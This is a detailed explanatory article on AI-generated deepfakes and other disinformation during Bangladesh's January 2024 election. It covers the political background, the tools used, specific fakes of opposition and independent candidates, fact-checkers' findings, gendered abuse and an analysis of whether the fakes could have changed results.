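# AI-generated deepfakes in Bangladesh's January 2024 election

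## The election of January 2024 and the tools used to make the fakes

Bangladesh, a South Asian country of about 170 million people, elected its twelfth parliament on 7 January 2024. In the months before the vote and on polling day, a small number of deepfakes circulated on Bangladeshi social media. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The targets included opposition politicians and independent candidates, and at least some of the makers used cheap commercial software. Bangladesh voted early in a year when more than fifty countries were due to hold elections, so journalists and researchers abroad soon cited the case as a warning.

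### An election without the main opposition

Crisis Group's *Beyond the Election* (2024) begins its account of Bangladeshi politics with two parties and the families that have led them. Sheikh Hasina heads the Awami League, the party of her father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, who led the country to independence in 1971. Ziaur Rahman, a military ruler, founded the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) in 1978. His wife, Khaleda Zia, later led it, and by 2023 their son, Tarique Rahman, was also leading it from exile in London.

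After military rule ended in 1990, the two parties alternated in power for fifteen years, and a non-partisan caretaker government ran each national election. Hasina returned to power in 2009. In June 2011 she used her parliamentary majority to remove the caretaker provision from the constitution, and much of the later conflict stems from that amendment. The BNP boycotted the 2014 election in protest, leaving the Awami League and its allies unopposed in more than half the constituencies. The BNP took part in 2018 but faced heavy harassment, and the Awami League and its allies won 96 per cent of the seats amid widespread allegations of ballot-box stuffing. Crisis Group thinks it quite possible that Hasina would have won both elections had they been reasonably fair.

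By 2023 her position was weaker. Inflation was high, foreign exchange was short, and BNP rallies were drawing hundreds of thousands of people. A rally in the capital, Dhaka, on 28 October turned into a street battle in which a police officer died, and the government responded with mass arrests. There is no exact count of those arrested. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2023) put the number at almost 10,000 opposition activists within the first month. According to Michigan Public (2024), the BNP told reporters that about 20,000 of its members had been jailed before the vote, but the government disputed the figure and denied any political motive. NDI/IRI (2024), a joint mission of two American democracy institutes on election violence, also cites reports of more than 20,000. The BNP's secretary general, Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir, was among those arrested. Some of the charges look absurd.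 Human Rights Watch repeats the case of an activist whom police accused of throwing petrol bombs at the October rally, although he had died three years earlier.

The United States had been pressing Hasina's government to hold a fair vote. It had imposed sanctions on members of the security forces over human rights abuses, and it threatened to refuse visas to anyone who undermined the election. Several Awami League figures responded by threatening the American ambassador, Peter Haas, and Hasina had to ask her party to leave foreign diplomats alone. The fakes drew on this dispute. *Deepfakes for $24 a month*, Parkin's December 2023 report in the Financial Times, brought the episode to foreign readers. It describes an AI newsreader who accuses American diplomats of interfering in the election.

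The BNP said it would boycott the election unless Hasina resigned and a neutral administration ran the vote. She refused, and the party stayed out. To avoid a repeat of 2014, when candidates won seats unopposed, the Awami League let its own members stand as independents against its official nominees. NDI/IRI counted 1,971 candidates, including 437 independents across 238 of the 300 constituencies. Critics considered the election a sham, but some of these local races were hard-fought. NDI/IRI found that campaign violence increased with the competitiveness of a seat and was typically between supporters of the party's nominee and supporters of an independent from the same party.

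The Awami League also made a deal with the Jatiya Party, a smaller party that it wanted on the ballot. It withdrew its candidates from 26 seats in the Jatiya Party's favour and gave up another six to minor allies, as its office secretary confirmed in The Daily Star's *Nat'l polls*. In those 26 seats, the Jatiya Party candidate's most serious rival could well be an independent. One of them was Gaibandha-1, in the north, where the Awami League first named a candidate and then pulled out under the agreement, as Raso reports in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, a check for the Bangladeshi fact-checking group Dismislab. A rumour that an independent had quit could matter in such a seat, even though the national result was never in doubt.

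The Awami League won, as expected. The Business Standard's *AL secures 222 seats, AL backed independents 59 in Bangladesh polls* gave the party 222 seats on the first count (the final figure was 224). Independents won 62 seats, and all but three of them were Awami League leaders. The Jatiya Party won 11.

The turnout is less clear. At 3 p.m., an hour before the polls closed, the secretary of the Election Commission put it at 27.15 per cent. After closing time the Chief Election Commissioner estimated around 40 per cent, which the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Ittefaq pointed out was a jump of 13 points in an hour. The next day he gave a figure of 41.8 per cent and said doubters were free to challenge it, according to bdnews24.com's *Voter turnout was 41.8% at polls, says CEC* (2024). Slow reporting from polling stations could explain part of the jump, but the official figure has never been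 generally accepted. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Heinmaa and Schaible, 2025), a study for the intergovernmental election body International IDEA, puts turnout below 40 per cent. The BNP next stood in February 2026, after Hasina's fall, and won. Turnout was nearly 60 per cent, according to local media figures relayed by the Australian broadcaster SBS.

### Facebook, photocards and the people who checked them

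Heinmaa and Schaible report that 44.5 per cent of Bangladeshis were online in early 2024 and 30.4 per cent were on social media, with men making up about two thirds of social media users. Television was still the main source of news, and parties preferred to campaign in person. Online politics mattered despite this limited reach, because the opposition had few other places left to speak. In TechRadar's *Bangladesh elections*, Miraj Chowdhury, founder of the Bangladeshi media research firm Digitally Right, called the internet both a major place for dissent and the main tool those in power used to shape the story.

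Facebook was the dominant social media platform in Bangladesh. Rahman and Dip (2024), in a study of election disinformation on the site of the fact-checking lab FactWatch, cite a market share of 93.64 per cent from the web analytics firm Statcounter. In 2021 the Awami League promised to train 100,000 "cyber warriors", and before the election it announced a network of nearly 8,000 people to spread its messages and rebut hostile ones. According to an analysis that Heinmaa and Schaible cite, only 19 per cent of the pages, profiles and groups pushing pro-Awami League content had the party's name in their titles, so a reader could easily mistake campaign material for the work of a local news page.

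News often reaches Bangladeshi Facebook users as a photocard, a picture with a headline or quotation set in a news outlet's own design. Outlets publish photocards because people share them. They are also very easy to forge, since a forger only has to copy the logo, typeface and colours and write a new quotation. In *How fake news photocards are hijacking media credibility* (Raso, 2026), the media scholar Sumon Rahman says they appeal to forgers because they take little work and seem to carry a newsroom's endorsement. Aman, in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, found that around the January vote forgers copied the cards of three major newspapers to attribute praise of the election to President Joe Biden, Ambassador Haas and the European Union.

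A forged photocard of this sort is a cheapfake, which is false media made without AI, for example by ordinary editing, adding a false caption or reusing old footage. Cheapfakes differ from deepfakes only in how they are made. An old clip of a riot with yesterday's date on it may mislead more people than a clumsy AI video, and it takes less time to make. People can believe even a poor fake. Aman, interviewed later for Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more*, described digital literacy in Bangladesh as dire.

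Five organisations did much of the checking. Dismislab, which started in December 2022, combines fact-checks with research on online manipulation. The Daily Star's *Spin doctors go into overdrive ahead of polls* identifies FactWatch as the lab of the same Sumon Rahman, a professor at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh. BOOM Bangladesh is the local team of an Indian fact-checking site, Rumor Scanner is Bangladeshi, and AFP is the French news agency. Rahman and Dip's study lists all except Dismislab as signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, which holds its members to common standards. Meta, Facebook's owner, had accredited AFP, FactWatch and BOOM as its checkers in Bangladesh, whereas YouTube and X had no such programme, according to Global Voices' *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions* (2024). This arrangement limits what can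 be known about the election's deepfakes. Rahman and Dip, for instance, worked only from published fact-checks and looked mainly at Facebook, so their figures exclude fakes that no checker picked up and may miss those that stayed on other platforms.

### The Cyber Security Act

Bangladesh's Digital Security Act of 2018 made it a crime to publish offensive, false, threatening or defamatory material by digital means, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 taka (roughly $2,500 to $4,150). In September 2023, four months before the vote, the government replaced it with the Cyber Security Act. The new law reduced the prison terms, but critics said it repackaged the old one.

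They objected both to the wording, which is broad enough to cover ordinary criticism, and to the choice of whom to punish. Under the 2018 act, the authorities sent a 15-year-old to juvenile detention for allegedly defaming Hasina on Facebook. Between August and November 2023, a police cyber unit shut down at least 700 groups, profiles and pages for allegedly spreading rumours. Heinmaa and Schaible, who collect these cases, conclude that enforcement often fell on the opposition while much of the disinformation came from pro-government actors. Parkin writes that pro-government outlets and influencers were also promoting AI fakes, and that selective enforcement made the problem worse. He asked the internet regulator what it was doing about online misinformation and received no reply.

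NDI/IRI heard repeatedly that both acts had led journalists to censor themselves, but also found some room for criticism of the government in leading newspapers and on social media. According to The Business Standard's *NDI-IRI calls for end to intimidation of journalists during polls in Bangladesh*, they did not ask for repeal, but wanted the government to bring the act into line with international standards and use it against online harms without damaging free speech. They also wanted social media companies to hire more people who knew the local language and politics. The government had promised a legal and ethical framework for AI, due between 2022 and 2024, but none had appeared.

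### How the three kinds of AI fake work

In an article about the election's deepfakes, BOOM remarked on how varied and affordable the tools had become. Three techniques appeared in Bangladesh, and they require quite different things of the user.

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. The maker needs a video of somebody doing something embarrassing or incriminating, and pictures of the target. Software finds the face in every frame, marks the position of the eyes, nose and mouth, and cuts the face out. A neural network then draws the target's face with the same pose and expression, and the program pastes it into the frame, matching the skin tone and blurring the edges.

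The older method of face swapping trains a network on hundreds or thousands of pictures of both people. One part of the network, the encoder, learns to reduce any face to a short code that captures its pose and expression. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from the code. To make the swap, the software encodes the face in the footage and rebuilds it with the target's decoder, which produces the target's face with the other person's expression. Newer programs skip this training because they use a network already trained on a very large number of faces, which can copy a likeness from a single photograph.

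Free programs of both types were available in 2023, so someone with time and a reasonably good computer could swap a face without paying for software. The $24 a month in Parkin's headline does not apply to this technique. Faults usually appear where the new face meets the old head: a visible edge along the jaw or hairline, a neck of a different colour, or a flicker when the person turns sideways or a hand crosses the face. The body can also reveal the fake, since it still belongs to someone else. A checker who finds the original video can prove that the face was swapped.

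For a talking photo, the maker needs only a script and one clear portrait. The service turns the script into computer-generated speech, works out from the sound what shape the mouth should have at each moment, and warps the photograph frame by frame to match. It usually adds blinking and a slight head movement. Raso found that the person who made the Gaibandha-1 video used the candidate's Facebook profile picture.

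D-ID, a company in Tel Aviv, sold a service of this kind, and Parkin traced one video of a BNP youth leader to its platform, though he gives no price for it. Faults in these videos are easier to notice than those in a good face swap. In the Gaibandha-1 video, the lips didn't match the words, and the voice sounded nothing like the candidate's. Anyone who knows the speaker will notice that a generic computer voice is wrong. A cloned voice would avoid this problem, but cloning requires recordings of the target and extra effort. Other common signs are smeared teeth and a head that moves while the shoulders stay frozen.

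A person making a fake with a stock avatar does not need a picture of anyone. A company films an actor, builds a digital presenter and rents it to customers. The customer picks a face and a voice from a catalogue, types a script and receives a finished clip. The customer can then easily add a studio background, a channel name and news pictures. HeyGen, a Los Angeles company, sold subscriptions to such a service from $24 a month in 2023. The presenter who attacked American diplomats was a HeyGen avatar called "Edward".

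Calling such a clip a deepfake stretches the word a little. The face belongs to a real actor who never spoke those lines, but viewers do not know him and the clip does not exploit his reputation. The setting deceives them by making a rented presenter look like a journalist at a real broadcaster. The picture quality tends to be better than in a talking photo because the company started from studio footage, so a checker can learn less from the lips and more from the stiff delivery and repeated gestures. The best evidence is the company's catalogue of presenters. Parkin, for example, identified "Edward" because the same man appeared in HeyGen's own advertising.

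Faults like these mattered a lot in Bangladesh because detection software was little help. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, a former Meta executive who founded the Tech Global Institute, a technology policy think-tank, told Parkin that reliable tools were lacking and that off-the-shelf products did especially badly with languages other than English. Checkers had to use slower methods, such as tracing a picture to its source or comparing a voice with the real one. These sometimes gave a firm answer, as in Gaibandha-1. In another case, which Parkin reported, the Tech Global Institute and the media non-profit Witness concluded only that a video of Tarique Rahman was "likely" AI-generated.

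## Fakes of opposition politicians in 2023 and the Financial Times report

### The fakes of Rumeen Farhana

The earliest of these fakes with a firm date appeared on 18 May 2023, nearly eight months before the vote. A Facebook page called Bangla News Point posted a short video of a woman identified as Rumeen Farhana, with the caption "Year 2013, When she was a student". Farhana is a barrister, a former BNP member of parliament and a vocal critic of Hasina's government. Several fact-checking groups soon reported on the video, according to Tabasum's fact-check for Dismislab, *Barrister Rumeen Farhana Falls Victim to Another Deepfake Video*. When Tabasum searched the page a year later, she found five false posts about Farhana, three of them deepfakes. Facebook had flagged two of the three, apparently including the one from 2023, but the 2023 video was still up.

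Foreign news coverage made Farhana known for a fake that appeared to show her in a bikini, but reports differ on whether it was a video or a picture. *AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide* (Swenson and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes a viral video from 2023. A photo caption in another printing of the story, *It is easy for anyone with a smartphone to create fake* (Swenson, 2024), adds that the maker used AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation also reported a deepfake video in *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?*, published by The Christian Science Monitor. The Daily Star, however, lists an image of Farhana in a bathing suit in the sea among faked pictures. The picture may have been a still from the video, or there may have been two separate fakes.

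The reel of 18 May is the most likely candidate for the bikini video, since the year fits and the page's operators specialised in this kind of material. Tabasum gives the caption but doesn't describe what the reel shows, so the match is uncertain. It seems safe to say that at least one deepfake video of Farhana circulated in 2023 and that two news agencies independently describe the bikini fake as a video. Nobody has published the name of its maker.

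Some later deepfakes of Farhana are easy to confuse with these. On 29 April 2024, the same page posted a video of a dance by the Indian actress Madhuri Dixit with Farhana's face swapped in. A clip from May appeared to show Farhana making a TikTok video on the Purbachal Expressway. Its maker had taken a reel that a singer, Pronome, posted on 1 May to promote a song, and replaced her face with Farhana's. The fake passed 3.5 million views and drew more than 33,000 reactions, compared with 17,500 reactions for the singer's own reel. BanglaFact, the fact-checking team of the Press Institute Bangladesh, lists another dancing deepfake from late June in a statement carried by Dhaka Stream. All of these appeared after the election, so the 3.5 million views do not show how widely the election's deepfakes spread. The accounts of the 2023 video do not include a view count.

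### From Nipun Roy to Tarique Rahman

On 30 July 2023 Facebook users began sharing a clip that supposedly showed Nipun Roy Chowdhury, a member of the BNP's central executive committee. In *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, another Dismislab check, Toma found that it was a face swap made from a web series scene with the Indian actress Sohini Sarkar. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the clip with the original scene. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported a deepfake of Roy in a swimming pool, which is probably the same clip, although its reporter placed it "during the campaign" and it had appeared more than five months before the vote. Toma does not mention the clip being removed. In January the foundation found that people were still sharing the fakes of both women, although fact-checkers had debunked them quickly.

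At about the same time, a video of Rashed Iqbal Khan, the acting president of the BNP's student wing, appeared on Facebook. Its maker had turned a portrait that Khan uploaded to his own page on 21 February into a talking photo, adding computer-generated speech in which he gave his age as 47. Toma noticed the logo of D-ID, the Tel Aviv company, in the picture and then checked the age. Khan was born in 1987, according to official records described in a media report she cites, so he was 35 or 36. He had also told an interviewer that he finished his higher secondary certificate in 2005.

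The Tech Global Institute told Parkin that the lie about Khan's age, though seemingly trivial, was meant to discredit him. Khan was in his mid-thirties, already rather old for a student leader, and another decade would have made him look ridiculous.

In September, BD Politico, an online news outlet, posted a clip on X of "Edward", the HeyGen presenter, in the studio of a channel called "World News". "Edward" accused American diplomats of interfering in the election and blamed them for political violence, and pictures of rioting appeared between his remarks. Parkin mentions that YouTube had already suspended several accounts in Venezuela for using AI newsreaders to spread disinformation in favour of President Nicolás Maduro. He does not report that X took the Bangladeshi clip down.

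The last of the fakes was probably the most dangerous politically. In early December a viral video seemed to show Tarique Rahman, the BNP's exiled leader, advising his party to "keep quiet" about Gaza so as not to displease the United States. Most Bangladeshis are Muslims and sympathy for the Palestinians is strong, so Parkin calls such a position potentially ruinous. Like the "Edward" video, the clip tied the opposition to Washington. BOOM reports that FactWatch judged it a deepfake, while the Tech Global Institute and Witness said only that this was "likely". None of them names the technique in the published accounts.

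Meta removed the Rahman video from Facebook after the Financial Times asked about it. BOOM does not say when FactWatch, one of Meta's accredited fact-checkers, checked the video, so it is unclear whether Meta already had its verdict when the newspaper asked.

### Why sexualised fakes are hard to answer

The fakes of Khan and Rahman each relied on a false statement that the man could deny and, in Khan's case, disprove with a date of birth. The bikini and swimming-pool fakes of Farhana and Roy depended on the women's bodies and the setting in which they were shown. The Daily Star describes this as "political pornification", meaning the use of women's bodies to discredit and dehumanise them in politics.

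Farhana attributed the effect to belief, telling Swenson and Chan, "They trust whatever they see on Facebook." Sayeed Al-Zaman, who studies social media at Jahangirnagar University, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that even poor-quality deepfakes were misleading people. If people believing the fakes were the whole problem, a fast and well-publicised fact-check would solve most of it.

Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, give reasons to doubt that it would. They interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45, in Bengali, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The women said that people blame and judge the woman in a sexual deepfake even when they know it is fake. One said that if such a clip of a girl goes viral, everyone immediately decides she must be "bad", whereas people excuse a boy. Another could not imagine explaining such a fake to her parents, because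 she may not discuss sex with them. To deny a sexual deepfake, a woman has to talk about the content that shames her.

The police did not seem likely to help much either. One woman said officers ask a victim why she put her photos on social media in the first place. Many of the women concluded that silence was safer than a complaint.

The case closest to politics involves a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi, whom Sultana and colleagues call Riya. She was outspoken and active in several student organisations. Some of her peers put her face into sexually explicit images and shared them in student networks, and the images eventually reached her relatives. Riya came under pressure to resign from every organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies, though neither required anyone to believe the images were real. She did not go to the police because she did not expect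 them to find the culprits and feared that publicity and retaliation would make things worse.

Fifteen interviews cannot show how common such reactions are. Sultana and colleagues recruited some participants through earlier ones, reached only women with some internet access, and did not interview police officers or platform staff. The interviews also do not concern the election, and an established politician with a party behind her may well be better placed than a student. Still, the study may help explain why the fakes of Farhana and Roy kept circulating after the fact-checks.

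These clips were part of wider abuse, which the Tech Global Institute measured by collecting about 25,000 public Facebook posts from the period up to 15 January 2024. It classed 1,400 of them as gendered attacks. Prothom Alo's *Women politicians attacked more on Facebook* reports that about 70 per cent of these attacks were sexual, such as calling the target a sex worker. About 19 per cent attacked beliefs, sexual orientation or minority status, and 10 per cent attacked behaviour such as drinking or going to late parties. BNP women were targeted ten times as often as Awami League women. Farhana and Roy were among the ten most attacked women, and Farhana and a colleague, Shama Obaid, together accounted for 345 posts. Hasina was also on the list, with 45 attacks, but 223 posts presented her favourably.

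The attacks on women were most frequent from February to August 2023, when the first Farhana video and the Roy clip appeared. They declined in the autumn and rose again in December. The figures cover insults, edited pictures, leaked personal details and many other kinds of attack, and newspaper accounts of the study do not give the share that involved AI, so the figures cannot be used as a count of deepfakes.

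Facebook's rules made the problem worse because they treat politicians as public figures, whom people have wide freedom to criticise, and don't distinguish between men and women. Its moderators may therefore leave up a post about a female politician that they would remove if she were a private person. Fowzia Afroz, the institute's chief of staff, told Prothom Alo that users also put stars, hashes or slashes between the letters of obscene words to get past the filters. According to The Daily Star's *Disinformation campaigns target women and minorities in Bangladesh*, the institute's keyword searches failed on posts that switch between Bengali and English, so its researchers had to build a list of abusive terms by hand and keep revising it.

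Afroz fears that such abuse will further reduce women's already low participation in politics. That is plausible, and the pressure on Riya to resign supports it, but nobody has measured the effect on women politicians.

The abuse continued after Hasina's government fell. In 2025 Tabasum documented a sexualised smear campaign against Tasnim Jara of the new National Citizen Party, with 20 posts in August alone. BanglaFact's statement in Dhaka Stream covers 27 false and offensive items about seven women, and 24 of the items date from after the July 2024 uprising. BanglaFact chose mainly women who became prominent through that uprising, so the ratio is not evidence that the abuse got worse. The figures are still evidence against treating sexualised fakes as one party's method, and Toma says she regularly sees them used against women leaders on both sides.

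### What the Financial Times showed

The Financial Times had published its report by 15 December 2023, when Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh grapples with deepfakes ahead of polls* (2023) summarised it. Parkin wrote that pro-government news outlets and influencers had for months been promoting AI disinformation made with cheap tools. He cited the "Edward", Khan and Rahman videos as evidence.

Parkin names BD Politico, which he describes only as an online news outlet, as having spread "Edward", but he names no page, influencer or uploader for the Khan and Rahman videos. He gives no view counts for any of the three and does not say who made or paid for them. His report is therefore good evidence that such fakes existed and that commercial software produced at least two of them. The evidence it gives for the role of pro-government promoters is largely his general statement.

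Other outlets soon repeated the claim in a stronger form. The Daily Star's *Pro-government outlets spreading AI generated misinformation, report finds* said that entities aligned with the government were using AI tools to make the videos. The Diplomat's *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* (2023) also said that pro-government outlets both produced and promoted the fakes. The difference between producing and promoting matters because an influencer can share a clip without knowing where it came from.

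The stronger claim may still be true. The Awami League stood to gain from all five fakes, and the Tech Global Institute found signs of organisation in the gendered abuse around them. About 300 identical posts appeared across different pages and groups, some within seconds of each other, and about 700 pages posed as news outlets or community organisations. The Daily Star reported that 93 per cent of the targeted attacks were on people outside the Awami League. Global Voices reported that in 2024 Meta accused the party and a think-tank of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" and removed a network linked to the party. None of this evidence connects anyone to a particular deepfake. A single enthusiast could also afford a subscription to the tools, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

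The companies that sold the software were better placed to answer it. D-ID told Parkin that it was "taking measures to block the user" behind the Khan video for breaching its terms, so it had evidently found an account, but it did not publicly name the holder. D-ID acted months after the video appeared, and blocking the account could not remove copies already on Facebook. HeyGen, X and BD Politico did not respond to the newspaper.

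Meta removed the Rahman video. BOOM later wrote that the company took down "the videos in question", but Parkin confirms only that one removal. AKM Wahiduzzaman, a BNP official, told him that the party had asked Meta to remove such content and that "most of the time they don't bother to reply". Wahiduzzaman is an interested party and there is no list of requests to support his complaint, but it is consistent with Meta removing the Rahman video when a foreign newspaper asked.

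Much of this evidence comes from one organisation, the Tech Global Institute. It assessed the Khan and Rahman videos for the Financial Times, its founder was the report's main expert, and it produced the study of gendered abuse. Its assessments of the two videos, at least, have separate support, from Toma on the Khan video and FactWatch on the Rahman video.

### Diya and Chowdhury on the danger

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, the institute's founder, thought technology companies were preparing for elections unlike Bangladesh's. Besides complaining that detection software fails outside English, she questioned the companies' focus on advertising. Google and Meta had just announced that campaigns would have to disclose digitally altered political adverts, but Diya pointed out that adverts play a smaller part in Bangladeshi politics than in Western campaigns. As far as published accounts show, all five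 of the 2023 fakes reached people as ordinary posts, so a disclosure rule for adverts would have caught none of them.

Diya told Parkin that she was less worried about the fakes themselves than about politicians exploiting public awareness of convincing fakes to dismiss genuine recordings. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. In an Indian example from the report, a politician said that a leaked recording in which he allegedly discussed corruption in his party was fake, but fact-checkers rejected his claim.

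Poor detection makes the problem worse, because a fact-checker who can say only that a false video is "likely" AI-generated will also struggle to prove that a real one is real. Rahman and Dip mention fake audio that circulated on Facebook before the election as "disclosed call records" of political figures, which could have made it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake. Fact-checkers did not examine this audio because it never went viral. But Parkin gives no example of a Bangladeshi politician benefiting from the liar's dividend in 2023, so Diya's argument was still a prediction for Bangladesh. The interviews by Sultana and colleagues also suggest that not everyone could benefit, because the women they spoke to did not expect even a true denial to protect them.

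Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told Parkin that AI disinformation in Bangladesh was "still at an experimentation level" and that people made most false content with conventional photo and video editing software. The count that Rahman and Dip published two months later supports him. They found three deepfake videos, or 1.9 per cent of the false election content in their sample. Chowdhury did not think this would last, since AI tools would let people produce disinformation "at a mass scale". He also expected little help from the platforms, whose attention to a country, he said, depends on its importance as a market.

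## False withdrawal videos at the polls and the first counts of deepfakes

On the weekend of the vote, deepfakes appeared of two women running for parliament in northern Bangladesh, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2. In the videos, each seemed to announce that she was withdrawing and to ask her supporters to vote for a rival. The BNP politicians in the 2023 fakes were not candidates, because their party was boycotting the election.

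Both women were independents, not BNP candidates. The rivals who stood to gain were two Jatiya Party candidates, Shamim Haider Patwary, who had held Gaibandha-1 since a 2018 by-election, and Shariful Islam Jinnah in Bogura-2. The Awami League had no candidate in either seat.

Nigar came from an Awami League family, and her mother headed the party in Sundarganj, the area that Gaibandha-1 covers. The Financial Express' *BNP expels two more central leaders for breaching discipline* lists Begum among four former BNP leaders in Bogura who took out nomination papers. She had been women's affairs secretary of the party's district branch, but she defied the boycott and stood without the party's backing.

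### The videos of Nigar and Begum

Both fakes were talking photos, and Aman found their wording remarkably similar. The caption on the Nigar video said she was withdrawing out of respect for the prime minister's decision. It told voters to go to the polling centres in groups and choose the plough, the Jatiya Party's ballot symbol, and thanked everyone who had worked for her. Hasina's Awami League had given up the seat to the Jatiya Party, so voters could believe that a candidate from an Awami League family had stepped aside at Hasina's request.

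A Facebook page called "Bornil Bogura" spread the Begum video. The Nigar video appeared on a page called "Gaibandha Gazette" and on another that impersonated Nigar. Aman noticed that "Bornil Bogura" and "Gaibandha Gazette" had started on the same day. The shared start date and the matching scripts are the best evidence of coordination behind any of the election's deepfakes. They suggest that one person or team made both videos, or at least that the makers worked from a shared template, but this evidence does not identify the makers.

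*Deepfakes, Disinformation & Rationality*, a student paper (Bhattacharya, 2024), mentions another page, "Bornil Nobabgonj", which posted a doctored 19-second clip of Khaleda Zia in November 2023. The clip had 70,000 to 80,000 views within about five days. The similar names could mean that the same people ran both pages, but "bornil" is an ordinary Bengali word for "colourful", and nobody has shown a connection.

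Accounts differ on when the withdrawal videos appeared. BOOM (2024) dates both to Saturday 6 January, the eve of the poll. Raso reports that the Nigar video was circulating on polling day, and The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook* (2024), which relies on the same check, says it surfaced then. Someone may have posted it on Saturday and fact-checkers may have found it on Sunday, but none of these accounts gives an upload time. A video posted on Sunday would have missed people who voted early that day, but would also have left Nigar less time to respond.

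Nigar responded quickly through her two genuine Facebook pages, which had about 4,000 and 6,500 likes. On polling day, both posted graphic cards and videos calling the withdrawal a rumour, along with pictures of her visiting polling centres. The page impersonating her had only four likes in the screenshot her pages shared. That page and its video were gone by the time The Daily Star wrote its report the same day, though it is unclear whether Facebook or the uploader removed them.

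Some viewers seem to have believed the videos. Aman and Raso both quote comments such as "Good initiative taken" and "Good news", and infer that many people thought the announcements were real. This is reasonable, but neither counts the comments or checks who wrote them, and fake accounts could have posted some. The comments are also weak evidence of lost votes, because a person who calls Nigar's withdrawal good news was probably not planning to vote for her.

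### A fake police chief and withdrawal rumours without AI

Another deepfake from the same days worked against the government. It showed Harun-or-Rashid, head of the Detective Branch of the Dhaka police, apparently advising people not to vote. Rumor Scanner traced the clip's circulation to 5 January. In the video he calls Hasina "my mother" and a liar, and complains that she has BNP members arrested for boycotting the vote. A serving police commander was very unlikely to say this in public, and some viewers may have taken the clip as a joke. But its message was the BNP's, and the Awami League had nothing to gain from it, so the election's deepfakes were not a purely pro-government campaign.

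False withdrawals did not need AI either. Aman describes several that spread over the same period:

- In another Bogura seat, the independent Syed Kabir Ahmed Mithu said that somebody had hacked his Facebook account and announced his withdrawal from it. He went to the police and held a press conference.
- In Naogaon-5, a fake account in the name of Dewan Sekar Ahmed Shishan, also an independent, posted a card in which he quit and endorsed the Awami League's candidate.
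- In Chattogram-8, a forged photocard in the design of the television channel DBC News carried the same sort of claim about Abdus Salam.
- Begum complained of a fake account that was spreading word of her withdrawal, separately from the video.

False withdrawal claims were common in this election, and the talking photo was only one way to spread them. Such claims work best late, when a candidate has little time to reply, and they suit a race between a party's nominee and an independent, who has no party organisation to contradict the rumour. Chakma's *Dueling false claims circulate about Khagrachhari candidates' withdrawal* found that people spread them again in February 2026, without AI, about two independents in the south-east.

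The AI version added the candidate's face and apparent voice. That may persuade some people who would doubt a card, though the wrong voice could also reveal that the video is fake. Nobody compared how voters responded to the two versions.

### How many votes the videos would have needed to change

Nigar won easily. Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024), citing the returning officer, reports 66,149 votes for her and 43,491 for Patwary, a majority of 22,658. The video would have changed the result only if more than 11,000 of the people who voted for her had switched to Patwary, or more than 22,000 had stayed at home. It may still have lost her some votes, since nobody knows what her majority would have been without it.

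Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, according to BOOM. Each supporter who switched from Begum to Jinnah would have changed the gap by two votes, because she lost one and he gained one, while each who stayed at home would have changed it by one. She would therefore have won without the video if it made 1,500 of her supporters switch, kept 3,000 at home, or made 1,000 switch and kept another 1,000 at home.

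These are small numbers for a Bangladeshi constituency. According to Aman, the two seats had about 720,000 registered voters between them. If the seats were roughly equal in size, 1,500 people would be less than half a per cent of the electorate in Bogura-2.

The margin shows how large an effect would have been enough to change the result, but not how large the effect was, so it doesn't establish that the deepfake lost Begum the seat. For the video to lose her a vote, a supporter had to see it before voting, believe it, miss or disbelieve any correction, and then act on it. If one in ten of her supporters who saw the video switched to Jinnah, it would have had to reach 15,000 of them to produce 1,500 switches. None of the fact-checks gives a view count for either video, so there is no way to tell whether 15,000 is realistic. In early 2024 fewer than a third of Bangladeshis used social media,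 and voters in Bogura-2 could also learn from neighbours or Begum's campaign workers that she was still running.

Even a survey of people who had heard that she had quit would not isolate the deepfake's effect, because some of them would have heard it from the fake account instead. Many other factors could also explain a margin under 3,000. For example, Begum had defied her party by standing, and she lost potential votes from BNP sympathisers who respected the boycott.

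BOOM acknowledges that it may be impossible to know how the video affected Begum's vote, and calls the case a worrying precedent. That description of the risk seems right to me if "precedent" means a method that could decide a close seat, not one known to have done so.

### FactWatch's count

On 4 February 2024, almost a month after the vote, FactWatch published the first systematic count of the election's false content. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) collected 200 fact-checks from FactWatch, AFP, BOOM Bangladesh and Rumor Scanner, covering the period from 15 November 2023, when the Election Commission announced the schedule, to polling day. Several fact-checks often dealt with the same post, so they removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 157 items by format, topic, target, channel and technique.

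Three of the 157 items (1.9 per cent) were deepfakes. Ordinary video made up 71.9 per cent, images 14 per cent and text 12.1 per cent. Many of the videos combined unrelated clips with a voiceover, or had a thumbnail that made a claim the video did not support. Rahman and colleagues called the deepfakes "amateurish" and were surprised that people had invested so little in the technique.

The targets were not what the Financial Times report might lead one to expect:

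| Target | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | over 43% |
| Awami League | 24% |
| Opposition parties, mainly the BNP | almost 22% |
| Media and civil society | 5.1% |
| Independents and other politicians | about 4.5% |

About two thirds of the items were aimed at the government or its party. Typical examples were false reports that the Election Commission had cancelled the vote or that the army was about to take over. Aman, who reviewed the election for Dismislab but did not count items, also found that both sides spread misleading material. On polling day, government supporters passed off a 2021 photograph of voters queuing at local elections as new, while their opponents reposted old footage of ballot-rigging.

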